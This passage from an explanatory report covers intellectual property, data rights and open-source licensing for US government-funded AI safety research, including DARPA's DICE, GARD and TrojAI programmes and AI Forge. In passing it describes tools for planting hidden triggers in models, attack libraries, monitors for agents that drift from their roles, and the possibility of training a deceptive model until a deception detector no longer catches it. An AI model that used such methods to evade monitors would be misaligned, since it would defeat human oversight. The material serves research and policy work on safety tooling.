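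Performers must also give DARPA 60 days' notice and get its consent before they sell or license technology developed under the agreement to a foreign firm. Ordinary product sales are exempt. If a performer goes ahead without approval, it must refund the development money, and the government gets a licence to use the technology for any purpose. The patent, data and foreign-access articles also apply, with suitable changes, to research subcontractors, so a lab cannot avoid them by letting a university sign the main agreement.

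### Cost sharing

Cost sharing means the performer covers part of the project's cost, with money or sometimes with resources such as staff time and equipment. Under the statute, the government should pay no more than the other parties combined for research agreements, where practicable.

A prototype agreement must meet one of four conditions, and cost sharing is only one of them. The others are:

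- A nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- A senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

If the parties use the cost-sharing condition, someone other than the federal government must pay at least a third of the total, or $1 million on a $3 million project. Most safety research teams could avoid this because they include a university. A frontier lab might also avoid it by qualifying as a nontraditional contractor, despite its size. A company qualifies if it has not recently held a defence contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards.

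A performer might still choose to share costs because doing so improves the data terms. Under the cost-sharing version of DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research*, the agency receives only government purpose rights in data that it orders after the project ends. A company that intends to sell the classification module commercially might value this, because the ordinary version would let DARPA give the module to a competitor for any use. The march-in terms are the same in both versions, so cost sharing does not remove the greatest risk to a lab's model.

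### CyPhER Forge

DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) shows how the agency can adapt data rights to an AI project, although the project is about aircraft testing rather than AI safety. DARPA wants each team to build a "digital twin", a model that predicts how an aircraft will behave, and an AI agent that uses the twin to choose and fly the most informative tests.

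DARPA requires government purpose rights in the twins and agents so that it can evaluate them, share them between teams and connect them to government systems. It expects to require only limited rights in the methods used to make these products, reasoning that companies may maintain the methods better if they sell them as commercial software or as an online service.

"Limited rights" also has a narrower meaning here than in a defence contract. The government may use the methods internally only to evaluate whether the work meets the agreement's requirements. The usual exceptions for emergency repairs, support contractors and foreign governments still apply.

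The programme has a 12-month first phase and an optional 18-month second phase. In the first phase, DARPA gets government purpose rights in all the data while it negotiates terms for the second phase with the teams. If DARPA drops a team after the first phase, it keeps those rights. By the end of the second phase, DARPA wants an agreement in principle on how the technology will reach government and industry users. DARPA set out these terms at the start, and the final agreements could differ.

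A safety project could divide its work in the same way. The government would receive government purpose rights in a finished deception detector and limited rights in the software that trains new detectors. The company could then sell that software as a service each time the government adopted a new model. A lab's base weights would need separate treatment, because the most valuable model in the example project belongs to the lab, whereas in CyPhER Forge DARPA supplies the detailed aircraft models from which the teams build their twins. The lab should state that its weights are neither a product of the project nor one of the "underlying methods".

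### Limits on bargaining

DARPA invites proposers to "redline" its templates, which means marking the changes they want. In both the research template and its *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, DARPA asks for a reason with each substantial edit and states that it will not evaluate the edits and may reject them.

Teams in DARPA's CyPhER Forge program may have little room to negotiate. Each team picks one of five agreement templates and submits it with any edits. If a team submits no edits, DARPA assumes that it accepts the terms. The agreements officer does not intend to negotiate unless necessary, can refuse every edit, and can drop a team that won't agree. A lab that wants to change a term should therefore propose replacement wording in its first submission, written so that the officer could accept it as is.

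The restrictions themselves can also affect a team's chance of winning. In CyPhER Forge, IP and data rights are the fourth of five evaluation criteria, which DARPA lists in order of importance. Several of its other recent solicitations consider whether IP restrictions would hinder "transition", the move from research to practical use:

- DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a programme on keeping groups of AI agents under control, considers the effect of the IP terms under the fourth of its five criteria. It also strongly encourages redlines.
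- DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) looks for proposals whose IP restrictions "will not significantly impact" transition. This is part of the second of three criteria.
- DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office-wide Announcement* (2025) also considers IP under the second of three criteria, and does so from the first three-page abstract. It may count cost sharing in a proposal's favour if the work is likely to have a commercial use.

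DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) is an important exception for safety researchers, because the office wants to reduce the risk of "misalignment of machine actions and human interests" and is therefore a natural place to propose alignment work. It strongly encourages redlines, and its criteria do not mention IP. Proposers may still not get generous terms, because the government chooses the type of agreement and negotiates its contents.

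Some restrictions would harm a proposal more than others. If a lab withholds its base weights but the detector also works on models the government already has, the restriction should do little to prevent transition. If the lab restricts the detector itself, DARPA may be paying for something only one company can maintain. Teams should explain this difference in their proposals.

Faster awards can also leave less room for negotiation. The Defense Sciences Office offers awards of up to $2 million within 30 days of selection, but only to proposers that accept prescribed stipulations in advance. That could suit a university with an open model and no trade secrets to protect, but a frontier lab would probably prefer to wait and negotiate.

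### British funders

Britain's main public funders of AI safety research are the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which resembles DARPA, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Bayh-Dole Act and the American data clauses do not apply to them, so their rights depend mainly on each project's agreement. In this way, British funding is closer to an other transaction than to an American grant.

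The default rule on who owns an invention is also different in Britain, where the Patents Act 1977 generally gives employers the inventions that employees make in the course of their normal duties. A British university is therefore less exposed to the problem that Stanford had with Holodniy's assignment agreements. A team with both British and American funding should compare the two agreements before signing either, because it cannot promise one funder exclusive rights in code that the other may already use or publish.

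### The American forms compared

The table covers new software and data. The performer owns its work under every form, but its control over that work varies considerably.

| Form | Ownership | Government's licence | Room to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Performer | Use of works for federal purposes, and a right to obtain and publish data | Some, mainly over what the team records and shares |
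| Civilian contract | Performer, which usually needs permission to claim copyright in software | Unlimited rights, with a narrower licence for software once the performer claims copyright | Some, through alternate clauses and the list of deliverables |
| Defence contract | Performer | Depends mainly on who paid | Some, but the government can't accept less than limited or restricted rights |
| Other transaction, on DARPA's research template | Performer | Government purpose rights with no end date, and unlimited rights in data that DARPA orders later | Wide in law, but DARPA can refuse any change |
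| Other transaction, on the template's cost-sharing version | Performer | Government purpose rights with no end date, including in data that DARPA orders later | The same, and the performer's money may strengthen its position |

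## Releasing funded tools as open source

A performer can usually release a government-funded tool as open source, even when the government has broad rights in it. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share the code under its terms. It can cover the same code as the licence in the funding agreement, because neither licence is exclusive.

### Two licences on the same code

A copyright owner can license the same program to any number of people, unless it has promised someone exclusive use. The university in the example project could therefore license its code to the agency through the funding agreement and to the public by putting a licence file next to the code, and it would still own the copyright. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, a 2019 solicitation for research on protecting AI models from deliberately misleading inputs, DARPA told proposers that they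 would own the software they developed and could use it commercially unless export control law or security classification prevented this.

The government still benefits from having its own licence to code that anyone can download, because that licence also covers versions and files that the university delivers but never publishes. It also has none of the public licence's conditions, such as rules about notices or sharing changes, so an agency could change the university's code and pass it to a contractor for government work without following them.

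Publishing has a drawback for the performer. If the government has only government purpose rights, it can't let a rival sell the code, but the rival doesn't need the government's help once the code is on a public website. The university can release later versions under different terms, but people who already have the open version can generally keep using and sharing it.

### The terms for DICE

In June 2026 DARPA published terms for DICE, its programme on groups of AI agents. Performers will build detectors that notice when an agent drifts from its assigned role, controllers that steer a model while it runs, and a public platform for testing both. The section on intellectual property is only a paragraph long:

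- DARPA expects performers to open-source most of their research, as public papers and source code, and encourages them to keep their rights in the code by using an open-source licence.
- DARPA intends to keep government purpose rights in every deliverable, including source code.
- Proposers that do not intend to open-source part of their research must explain why in the proposal.

A university that releases code under an open-source licence still owns the copyright and can enforce the licence's conditions. It could not do so if it put the code in the public domain.

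Government purpose rights are narrower than the unlimited rights that usually come with full defence funding, so a DICE performer with a good reason not to publish could keep the commercial market for its code to itself. However, these terms are only planned, and DARPA may use procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or other transactions for DICE, so a performer should check that its agreement limits the government to government purpose rights.

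DARPA does not list acceptable reasons for keeping research closed. A proposer could reasonably cite a partner's trade secrets, or code that would help someone attack a system already in use. A desire only to preserve commercial options would probably be harder to justify, although the terms do not rule it out.

Suppose the university builds its deception detector on these terms, releases version 1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and then delivers version 2 to DARPA without publishing it.

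| Who | Version 1, released | Version 2, delivered but not released |
|---|---|---|
| The university | Any use, including selling it or offering it under other terms as well | Any use |
| DARPA and other agencies | Any use under the public licence, or government purposes without that licence's conditions | Government purposes |
| A company the government hires | Any use under the public licence, including in its own products | Government work only |
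| A frontier lab or an independent researcher | Any use under the public licence, including in a closed product | None without the university's permission |

The government's position is similar for both versions, but the frontier lab's position differs. Labs run the models that most need a deception detector, so the university's decision to publish may matter more for safety than the exact scope of the government's licence.

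### Checks before release

The university needs to know who owns each part of the code. It usually owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, but students may own their work, and the lab owns what its engineers write. Code that federal employees write as part of their duties has no copyright in the United States. The team should get written permission from every other owner before it publishes anything.

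Outside contributions raise the same problem after release. Two Six Labs built Armory, a testbed for measuring how well models withstand attacks, under the GARD programme. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, 27 people have contributed code to the original version. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that only company staff can accept outside changes, and that engineers who approve a change are as responsible for it as if they had written it. These rules protect the quality of the code, but a project should also protect its ownership by asking contributors to confirm that they have the right to submit their work.

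Code copied from other projects keeps its original licence. If the detector includes a file under a copyleft licence, which requires people who share modified versions to use the same terms, the university may have to release the whole detector on those terms. The university also can't license that file to the government free of the original owner's conditions, so it needs the contracting officer's approval before delivering it. Tools that a performer uses but doesn't deliver can also create obligations. In the GARD solicitation, DARPA warned proposers that they might have to cover the government's legal liability from such tools.

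The funding agreement may also restrict publication. Defence policy is to leave fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, as unrestricted as possible. But for DICE, DARPA expects some awards to require its permission before a team publishes any results. DARPA could therefore expect a team to open-source its code but require the team to get permission first.

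In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a solicitation for research on models that can explain their decisions, DARPA asked performers with restricted awards to allow four weeks for this review. A university subcontractor could do unrestricted fundamental research even if the main contractor's work was restricted, but the main contractor had to justify the difference in its proposal. A university that joins a company's team should therefore make sure the company's proposal includes this justification.

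The lab's confidentiality agreement with the university is a separate restriction that DARPA can't waive. Before release, the team should remove details of the lab's model from both the latest version of the code and its entire history, because version control tools keep every earlier version. The simplest method is to publish a clean copy with no history. Two Six Labs planned to keep internal planning notes on a closed server that copied code from the public repository, so that the notes would not leak into that repository.

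Finally, before it publishes the code, the university should decide whether it wants a patent, because publication limits its chance to file. It should also check whether anyone else has a patent on the method. If the lab has one, the university's open-source licence does not protect users from the lab's patent claims, because the university can't license a patent it does not own.

### MIT, Apache 2.0 and copyleft

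For DICE, DARPA accepts the licences on the Open Source Initiative's list of popular licences. The list includes the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences and the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | GPL version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conditions for sharing the code | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Keep the notices, include the licence and mark changed files | Keep the notices and provide the source code of the whole modified program under the GPL |
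| Can a company sell a closed version? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Express patent licence | No | Yes | Yes |
| If a user sues over patents in the code | No provision | The user loses the patent licence | The user breaks the licence and may lose all rights under it |

The MIT licence is the shortest and simplest of these licences. Cloudsmith's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists it as having no patent grant. Some lawyers think that permission to use the software implies a licence to any patent the owner holds on it, but a frontier lab's lawyers would probably prefer not to rely on that theory.

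Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code also gives users a free, worldwide patent licence. It covers only the patent claims that the contribution itself would infringe, alone or in combination with the rest of the project. If a university had a patent on a method for detecting deception from a model's activations and released its detector under Apache 2.0, a lab could build that detector into a commercial product without paying for the patent. A company that wrote a detector from scratch using the same method would still need a licence from the university.

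This limit allows the university to earn something from the patent after release, but the university can no longer promise one company exclusive use of the method. If it has already made that promise, it should not use Apache 2.0. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the detector infringes a patent, loses the patent licence. This discourages companies from adopting the tool and then suing its other users.

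The GPL would stop a company from selling an improved detector while keeping the improvements secret. But it requires sharing source code only when someone gives a copy of the program to others, so a lab that ran a modified detector on its own servers to monitor its own model could keep its changes private. Since labs are likely to use safety tools this way, the GPL might discourage them from adopting a tool while doing little to make them share their changes. The related Affero GPL also requires anyone who lets others use a modified program over a network to offer those users the source code, but it might still not cover a purely internal monitor.

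A university that owns all of the code can release it under the GPL and sell separate licences to companies that want to keep their changes private, which is a common way to earn money from open software. The government would not need to buy a separate licence for government work, because it already has a licence to the university's code.

For most safety tools, Apache 2.0 seems the best choice. It lets labs adopt the code easily and settles the main patent question, though it involves a few more formalities than MIT. MIT is reasonable when nobody involved has or wants a patent.

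### Code written by AI agents

Open-source licences depend on copyright, which requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 2026. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over a model's output to be its author. A person can still own the parts they wrote, their creative changes to the output, and an original selection or arrangement of it. Courts have not yet settled how much a programmer must contribute to own the copyright in software written with an AI agent.

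Suppose an AI agent wrote 9,000 of the detector's 10,000 lines of code from short instructions, and the researchers wrote the other 1,000. The university puts an open-source licence on all of it. It could probably enforce the licence for the researchers' lines, and perhaps for the overall structure if the researchers designed it. Anyone could copy most of the agent's lines without following the licence.

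If an AI agent's code isn't protected by copyright, a university that releases it under the MIT licence loses little more than the right to insist on its copyright notice. The loss is much greater under the GPL, because a company could take the code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product. The university might argue that the company had accepted the licence as a contract, but that would be harder to prove against someone who had only downloaded the files. The patent licence in Apache 2.0 should still apply because it doesn't depend on copyright, although the patent needs a human inventor.

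A performer that wants to control how others use AI-written code has to keep it as a trade secret, unpublished. DARPA's advice to keep rights in source code by using an open-source licence is much less useful to a team that has no copyright in most of its code.

A licence is still useful on such a project. The university can use it to assure users that it does not object to their using the code, to disclaim responsibility for defects, and to license whatever people did write. A US owner must generally register a copyright before suing, and must disclose any substantial AI-generated parts to the Copyright Office. The team should therefore record what people wrote or substantially changed, which is fairly easy if it labels each change as it goes.

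AI agents can also reproduce other people's code from their training data. If an agent copied a long passage from a GPL project, the original author would still own that passage, and the university could not release it under the MIT license. Before publishing, a team should run its code through a tool that looks for close matches with public projects.

### What earlier programmes released

Similar terms were used for about ten years before DICE. The table also includes TrojAI, a programme on detecting hidden "Trojan" behaviour in AI models. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran it with the Army. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) contains the programme's terms.

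| Programme | Year of solicitation | What the agency wanted | Government's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2016 | IP terms in line with open-source practice, which it strongly encouraged | At least government purpose rights |
| GARD | 2019 | IP terms in line with open-source practice, and an open-source testbed | At least government purpose rights |
| TrojAI | 2019 | Source code in a public repository, probably under a permissive licence such as MIT | Dependent on the type of award |
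| DICE | 2026 | Most research open-sourced, with reasons for any exceptions | Government purpose rights in all deliverables |

DARPA has moved from encouraging open release to expecting it, while asking for much the same rights for the government. All four programmes date from after 2015, and agencies do not use such terms for all AI security work, so this is a pattern in a few programmes, not a general rule.

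GARD's most popular tool is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks on AI models and defences against them. IBM had released it as open source before the programme began. GARD "made it better", programme manager Bruce Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. ART therefore combines IBM's background IP with additions that DARPA helped to fund. The government's rights may differ between these parts, but the whole library is available to the public under the MIT licence.

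pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts about 1.9 million downloads of ART, including automated downloads by testing systems. Its upkeep is less impressive. The latest version listed on pepy.tech, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025, and a June 2026 snapshot in OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0* shows that developers last changed the public code in December 2025. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* records a critical security flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10, in all versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files without a standard safety setting, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code. Users should avoid loading untrusted models with that component.

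Armory has had an MIT licence from the start, but according to Ecosyste.ms, its original repository has a notice directing people outside GARD to a successor, armory-library. Two Six Labs began the successor in 2023 as a copy of the original, for a Defense Department programme on testing AI systems. It kept the new code on a closed server for most of that year because the department's AI office had not decided how the programme should handle open source. The MIT licence did not prevent this, and the GPL would not have either, because a copyright owner is not bound by its own public licence. An agency that wants continuous public access to new versions therefore has to require it in the agreement.

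Two Six Labs later published armory-library. Safety's *Armory-library* lists its latest release as June 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the code in July 2025. depscope's *armory-library* lists three downloads a week. Few people appear interested in reviving the project, though the licence still allows anyone to do so.

TrojAI produced public datasets as well as code. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an open-source tool that creates AI models with hidden triggers. The user chooses the type of tampering, the model design and the number of models, and the software trains them. Researchers need many such models because they can measure a detector's accuracy only if they know which models contain a Trojan. The programme planned to publish about 1,000 reference models in its first stage, some clean and some tampered with. It also planned to publish, after the programme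 ended, the research messages that performers had sent one another.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme engaged with outside researchers less than its managers had hoped, despite running a public leaderboard. But they found that the datasets helped researchers around the world develop new methods. The programme has ended, but IARPA's *TrojAI* page still links to the leaderboard, documentation and datasets.

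DARPA required performers in its Explainable AI programme to deliver all their software as source code, as far as their IP terms allowed, and scheduled the final toolkits for 2021. The company Kitware assembled the Explainable AI Toolkit from this research. One of its packages, xaitk-saliency, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. It is released under BSD, a permissive licence similar to MIT. The package is among the software that armory-library, a product of later government work, can use.

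### Where openness stops

A free tool may depend on things that aren't freely available. The university might publish all the code for its deception detector, but the detector's learned parameters would work only with the lab's model. Without that model or its recorded activations, outsiders could read the code but couldn't check whether the detector works. The open-source licence may also have little effect on the parameters, because they probably aren't protected by copyright.

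The design of DICE reflects the same limit. Performers must build an adaptor that connects their tools to any AI agent. DARPA suggests that the adaptor could read internal activations in open-weight models, but might reach only the agent's memory and other inputs when the model is closed. A method that depends on activations could therefore be entirely open source and still be useless to anyone with only ordinary access to a frontier model.

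TrojAI had this problem with large language models. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme could not begin work on them until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, three years after the programme started. Open weights can also have restrictive terms. Meta's original licence for LLaMA allowed only non-commercial research, so a company could not have built a product on that model.

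The terms on a tool's data can restrict its use as much as the licence on its code. Armory's code has an MIT licence, but Two Six Labs' *Dataset Licensing* lists different terms for Armory's test datasets. The xView collection of satellite images is limited to non-commercial use, and for two other datasets the company relies on fair use instead of a licence. A firm could run Armory's code to test a commercial product but might have to replace some of the data.

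The university can reduce these problems by building a second version of its detector for an open-weight model and publishing it with the activations and test prompts. Outsiders could then check the method, although good results on an open model would not prove that the method works equally well on the lab's model. The team should budget for this, because repeating the experiments could take a lot of computing.

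### Arguments against open release

One objection to releasing safety tools is that people can misuse them. The TrojAI framework makes models with hidden triggers, and ART includes working attacks. Even a deception detector could be misused, because a developer could use it to train a model until it no longer detected the model's deception. A government that planned to rely on the detector might therefore want to keep it secret.

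The usual argument for releasing attack tools is that defenders need them to test their systems and that most of the methods are already published. This is fairly convincing for TrojAI, since nobody could have developed or compared detectors without tampered models. It is weaker for the deception detector, because people who build deceptive models would benefit from having the exact detector as well as the general method.

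Teams can address much of this risk by withholding part of their work. TrojAI's evaluators published some models and kept others secret, then ran the performers' detectors on the secret ones. For DICE, DARPA plans to publish the testing platform but hide the final test scenarios from the competing teams. Similarly, the university could release its code and one trained detector but keep other detectors and test prompts private for checking important models.

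Some tools are too specific to release at all. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA asked for tools to attack the AI systems in military ground vehicles and drones, so that it could find their weaknesses before an enemy did. It expected some of the work to be secret and required the main contractors to be able to handle classified material. Releasing a tool that exposes flaws in one military system would help an enemy a lot but do little for the public, whereas general methods for testing commercial models are useful to many more people.

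The other main objection is commercial. If a start-up spends two years building a monitor and then publishes it under the MIT license, a larger company can immediately sell the same product. Investors may not fund a company in that position, and a company with no income can't maintain its tools. DARPA expects open release, but the start-up could propose to publish its research papers and basic library while keeping the product built on them closed.

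Supporters of open release answer that companies can sell support, hosting or custom versions of free software. They can also argue that the public has already paid for the research, and that outsiders should be able to inspect a tool people rely on for safety. These are good arguments for universities, which rarely earn much from software, and for shared tools such as testbeds. They're less persuasive for a small company with one product, particularly if it paid for part of the development.

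The record of ART and Armory suggests that maintenance deserves more attention in this debate. An open licence allows anyone to fix a tool but doesn't require anyone to do it. An agency that wants a safety tool to last could pay for several years of maintenance after the research ends, which would probably cost far less than developing a replacement.

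## AI Forge: open licences for university research on company models

On 1 June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Frontier labs supply access to their models, and the agencies want the universities to release their results under open-source licences. CAISI works closely with both agencies. AI Forge resembles the example project, but it avoids some of the hardest questions about weights because the labs keep the weights.

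DARPA says that companies neglect many of the AI problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, which led to a list of 15 research challenges. The partners plan to revisit the list every six months, according to NSF. By November they had a second list, with nine challenges and a fourth research area called AI assurance, as GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows. GovSignals is the company that operates the programme's online platform. (It now gives CAISI's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

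### How money, models and results move

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, DARPA's programme manager, Marge (2026), presents AI Forge as a forum where each group contributes something and gets something back.

| Group | What it contributes | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Research teams | Funding, model credits and computing |
| Frontier labs | Model credits, computing and advice | Intellectual property, early software releases, potential recruits, and help from DARPA with clearances for secure facilities |
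| Defence and intelligence agencies | Security problems, use cases and operational data | Demonstrations and prototypes |

DARPA leads a Governing Council, with NSF as co-lead, that provides the base funding and approves each project. A nonprofit organisation, Riverside Research, manages the forum. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process for each round:

1. Universities join the forum, and Riverside Research sends the call for proposals to the members.
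2. Each interested university submits an abstract of up to five pages, which Riverside Research passes to the Governing Council.
3. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

The money therefore appears to go from the government to Riverside Research and then to the universities. A frontier lab that only supplies model credits and advice does not appear to be a party to any contract in this chain. But a university may include an industry partner in its team if Riverside Research approves. A lab that joined as a research subcontractor would probably have to accept some of the government's terms.

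Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. An independent AI safety nonprofit would have to join a university's team. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres can't take part.

### Funding and participation

DARPA first described the size of the projects in a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), and has since changed some of the figures.

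| Date | Figures |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year |
| Late August 2026 | A first-cycle cap of $1.5 million per project, 12-month awards, 129 participating institutions, and no active projects or published results |
| Late November 2026 | A second set of challenges, with no awards announced on the forum's home page |

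The 129 institutions are forum participants, not award recipients. DARPA counted nearly 130 responses from universities to the June request. The responses showed interest but did not commit anyone to particular terms.

The $1.5 million cap includes overhead. A university that charges overhead at 50% of direct costs has $1 million to spend on salaries, students and travel, and $500,000 for overhead. Computing is provided in addition to this. Teams estimate how much they need, and GovSignals reports that there is no fixed ceiling for each project. This helps interpretability research, where repeating an experiment across many layers of a model can require a lot of computing.

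Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. So a university with several strong safety groups has to choose between them, although its researchers can join another university's team. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project.

### From MIT to Apache 2.0

In the June request, DARPA said that forum participants should share the intellectual property from each project, preferably under a liberal open-source licence such as MIT. It told universities that could not accept a shared framework not to respond. Most funders leave this issue until they negotiate the award, but DARPA tried to settle the principle before asking for proposals.

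Under the more specific terms in place by late August, teams should use permissive licences for what they deliver. The programme encourages Apache 2.0, but a team may use an equivalent licence if the government approves. MIT, which DARPA had earlier given as an example, therefore now needs approval. The change suits companies because Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence and MIT does not. A copyleft licence such as the GPL would probably not qualify.

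An open-source licence sets out what people may do with a copy of the code, but it doesn't oblige the university to publish it. A team could in principle deliver its detector to the forum under Apache 2.0 and publish nothing. Any member could then pass the code on to outsiders, so it would stay within the forum only as long as every member chose to keep it there. Marge's list of benefits for companies includes early software releases, which suggests that companies may see some code before the public does. A team that cares about public access should write a publication date into its proposal.

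### Disclosing earlier work

Universities must disclose the background IP they bring to a project, including material they have already released under a permissive licence and material that they or others still restrict. They must also list earlier federally funded work, even if anyone can download it.

The list lets the government see whether a supposedly open tool depends on something closed. Suppose the university's detector uses a library that belongs to a start-up. The university could release its own code under Apache 2.0, but nobody could run the detector without a licence from the start-up. The government would want to know this before paying for the work.

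Patents create a less visible problem because the patent licence in Apache 2.0 isn't limited to inventions from the funded project. If another department at the same university patented a way of compressing activations in 2022 and the team builds it into its detector, releasing the detector could give every user a free licence to that patent.

Users could be worse off if the university had already granted a start-up exclusive rights to that patent. The university might be unable to license it to anyone else, and the start-up could sue people who had relied on the open release. Before the team chooses a method, it should therefore ask its patent office to check the university's own portfolio.

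The programme doesn't require a freedom-to-operate analysis with the abstract. This analysis is a search for other people's patents that might block the use of a technology, and it can be expensive. Leaving it out at this stage is sensible because most abstracts will not win funding, but the government may then select a project before anyone knows whether a third party's patent covers the method.

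### Rights beyond the open licence

The government and the labs can use released code under the open-source licence like anyone else, which settles most questions about that code. The licence does not determine who may use material that the team delivers but does not make public, such as recorded activations, test prompts or a detailed report on a model's weaknesses.

The government's rights in the universities' work depend partly on the type of agreement it has with Riverside Research, which the agencies have not announced. If it is a defence procurement contract, the usual data rights clause would probably pass down to the universities and give the government unlimited rights in software that it fully funded. A cooperative agreement would give the government the federal-purpose licence and the broad right to obtain data. Under either, the Bayh-Dole Act would also require universities to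 report their inventions. An "other transaction" agreement could contain almost any terms.

Two details hint that the underlying agreement is a procurement contract. DARPA asked universities about their experience with "flow-down clauses", which are terms that a main contractor must pass to its subcontractors, and universities must meet a basic security standard for federal contract information. But agencies can put similar terms in other kinds of agreement, so a university should ask Riverside Research which kind this is.

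A university may not have long to negotiate. In the June request, DARPA asked whether each university had ever signed a subcontract with such clauses within 30 days of selection. It asked those that had not to name the terms that usually cause delay, and gave IP rights and publication restrictions as examples. A university could raise its objections in that answer, which is easier than raising them after the council has chosen its project and the 30 days have begun.

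### What cloud access allows

In its first cycle, the programme gives teams cloud access to models and computing, but not hardware or copies of a lab's models to run on their own machines. Each team estimates how many model credits it needs, much as a company would estimate its bill for a commercial AI service.

This protects the lab's weights better than any data rights clause could. The university can't leak or deliver a file it has never had, and the government can't order the file from the university. The lab also doesn't need to persuade a contracting officer that weights are software.

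However, it also restricts the research. An ordinary cloud interface accepts a prompt and returns an answer without the activations that produced it. The deception detector in the example project reads those activations, so the team could not train it on a closed model with ordinary access.

Causal experiments require even more access, because the researchers' software must be able to overwrite activations as well as read them. To test whether a pattern in one layer causes a model to deceive or only accompanies deception, the team can record that layer's activations while the model answers honestly, insert them while the model processes a prompt that usually leads it to deceive, and see whether the answer changes. If the model answers honestly 10% of the time without the inserted activations and 85% of the time with them, the intervention raises the rate of honest answers by 75 percentage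 points.

DARPA did not sort its 15 first-cycle challenges by the access they require, but its descriptions suggest roughly the following division.

| Access needed | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Model internals or control of training | Causal interpretability; steerability built into the model; resistance to corrupted training data; secure continual learning |
| Ordinary access for part of the work | Automated explanations; interpretability of AI agents; records of where a system's components came from; intervention while an agent is running |
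| Ordinary access | Finding the causes of long-term failures from outside the model; evaluating AI systems for science; sandboxing; predicting how agents will perform; defence against adaptive attackers; defence of multi-agent systems; robustness benchmarks |

On this count, ordinary access is enough for seven of the challenges and for part of the work on four more. For example, DARPA suggests that a team could correct a misbehaving agent by overriding its prompt, withdrawing its tools or steering its activations, and only steering its activations requires access to the model's internals. The remaining four challenges would be very difficult on a closed model. One of them is steerability, for which DARPA suggests fine-tuning and methods that alter a model's internal representations.

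A team can avoid some of these limits by developing its method on an open-weight model, which it could run on rented cloud computers. But the programme involves frontier labs mainly because of the strongest closed models.

Alternatively, the university could send its code to the lab, whose engineers would run it on the closed model and return only the results both sides had agreed to share. The detector could be open source while the activations stayed in the lab. The lab could also fine-tune a model on the university's data and let the team query it through the cloud. Both options need staff time as well as credits, and the programme has not publicly promised either.

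Cloud access also lets a lab update or withdraw a model during a 12-month project, and the team may then be unable to repeat even simple tests. DARPA wants some of the projects to produce repeatable benchmarks, so teams should ask for access to a fixed version until the end of the project. If the lab can see the team's prompts, it could fix any weaknesses they reveal before publication, which would be good for users but could make the published results look wrong.

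### What the labs gain and avoid

The terms are generous to frontier labs. A lab can use the released tools in its closed products and meet researchers it may want to hire. DARPA also says that companies can gain credibility in national security and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. DARPA has an interest in attracting companies, but influence over future testing methods could be valuable to a lab that expects to sell to the government.

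A lab that stays outside the funded research also avoids the main risks of being a performer. It doesn't have to prove that private money paid for its model, mark its files with the correct legends, or negotiate march-in terms. Those obligations would matter only if it joined a team, contributed its own code, or let its engineers invent something jointly with the university.

In exchange, the lab gives up any exclusive claim to the results. Its competitors can use the same detector on the same terms even if they contributed nothing, so each lab has a reason to let others supply the credits. DARPA tries to reduce this problem by limiting the programme to "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that helps a whole industry before companies begin competing over products. That description fits a shared benchmark well but a monitoring tool less well, because a lab with a better monitor might win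 customers from its rivals.

The lab also risks its reputation. A university could use the free credits to discover that the lab's model deceives users more often than a competitor's, and publish the comparison. A lab might therefore ask to review papers before publication. A short review to remove confidential details would be reasonable, but a right to block unwelcome results would defeat much of the purpose of the research.

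### What universities give up

A university mainly loses the chance to sell exclusive rights, because a start-up has little reason to pay for a method when every competitor can use the university's code for free. For most teams this is a small sacrifice in return for up to $1.5 million and computing they could not otherwise afford. The sacrifice is larger for a team that hopes to found a company or has already spent years on a valuable tool. Such a team could propose a separate open tool and keep its earlier work out of the project, as long as the new tool doesn't depend on that work.

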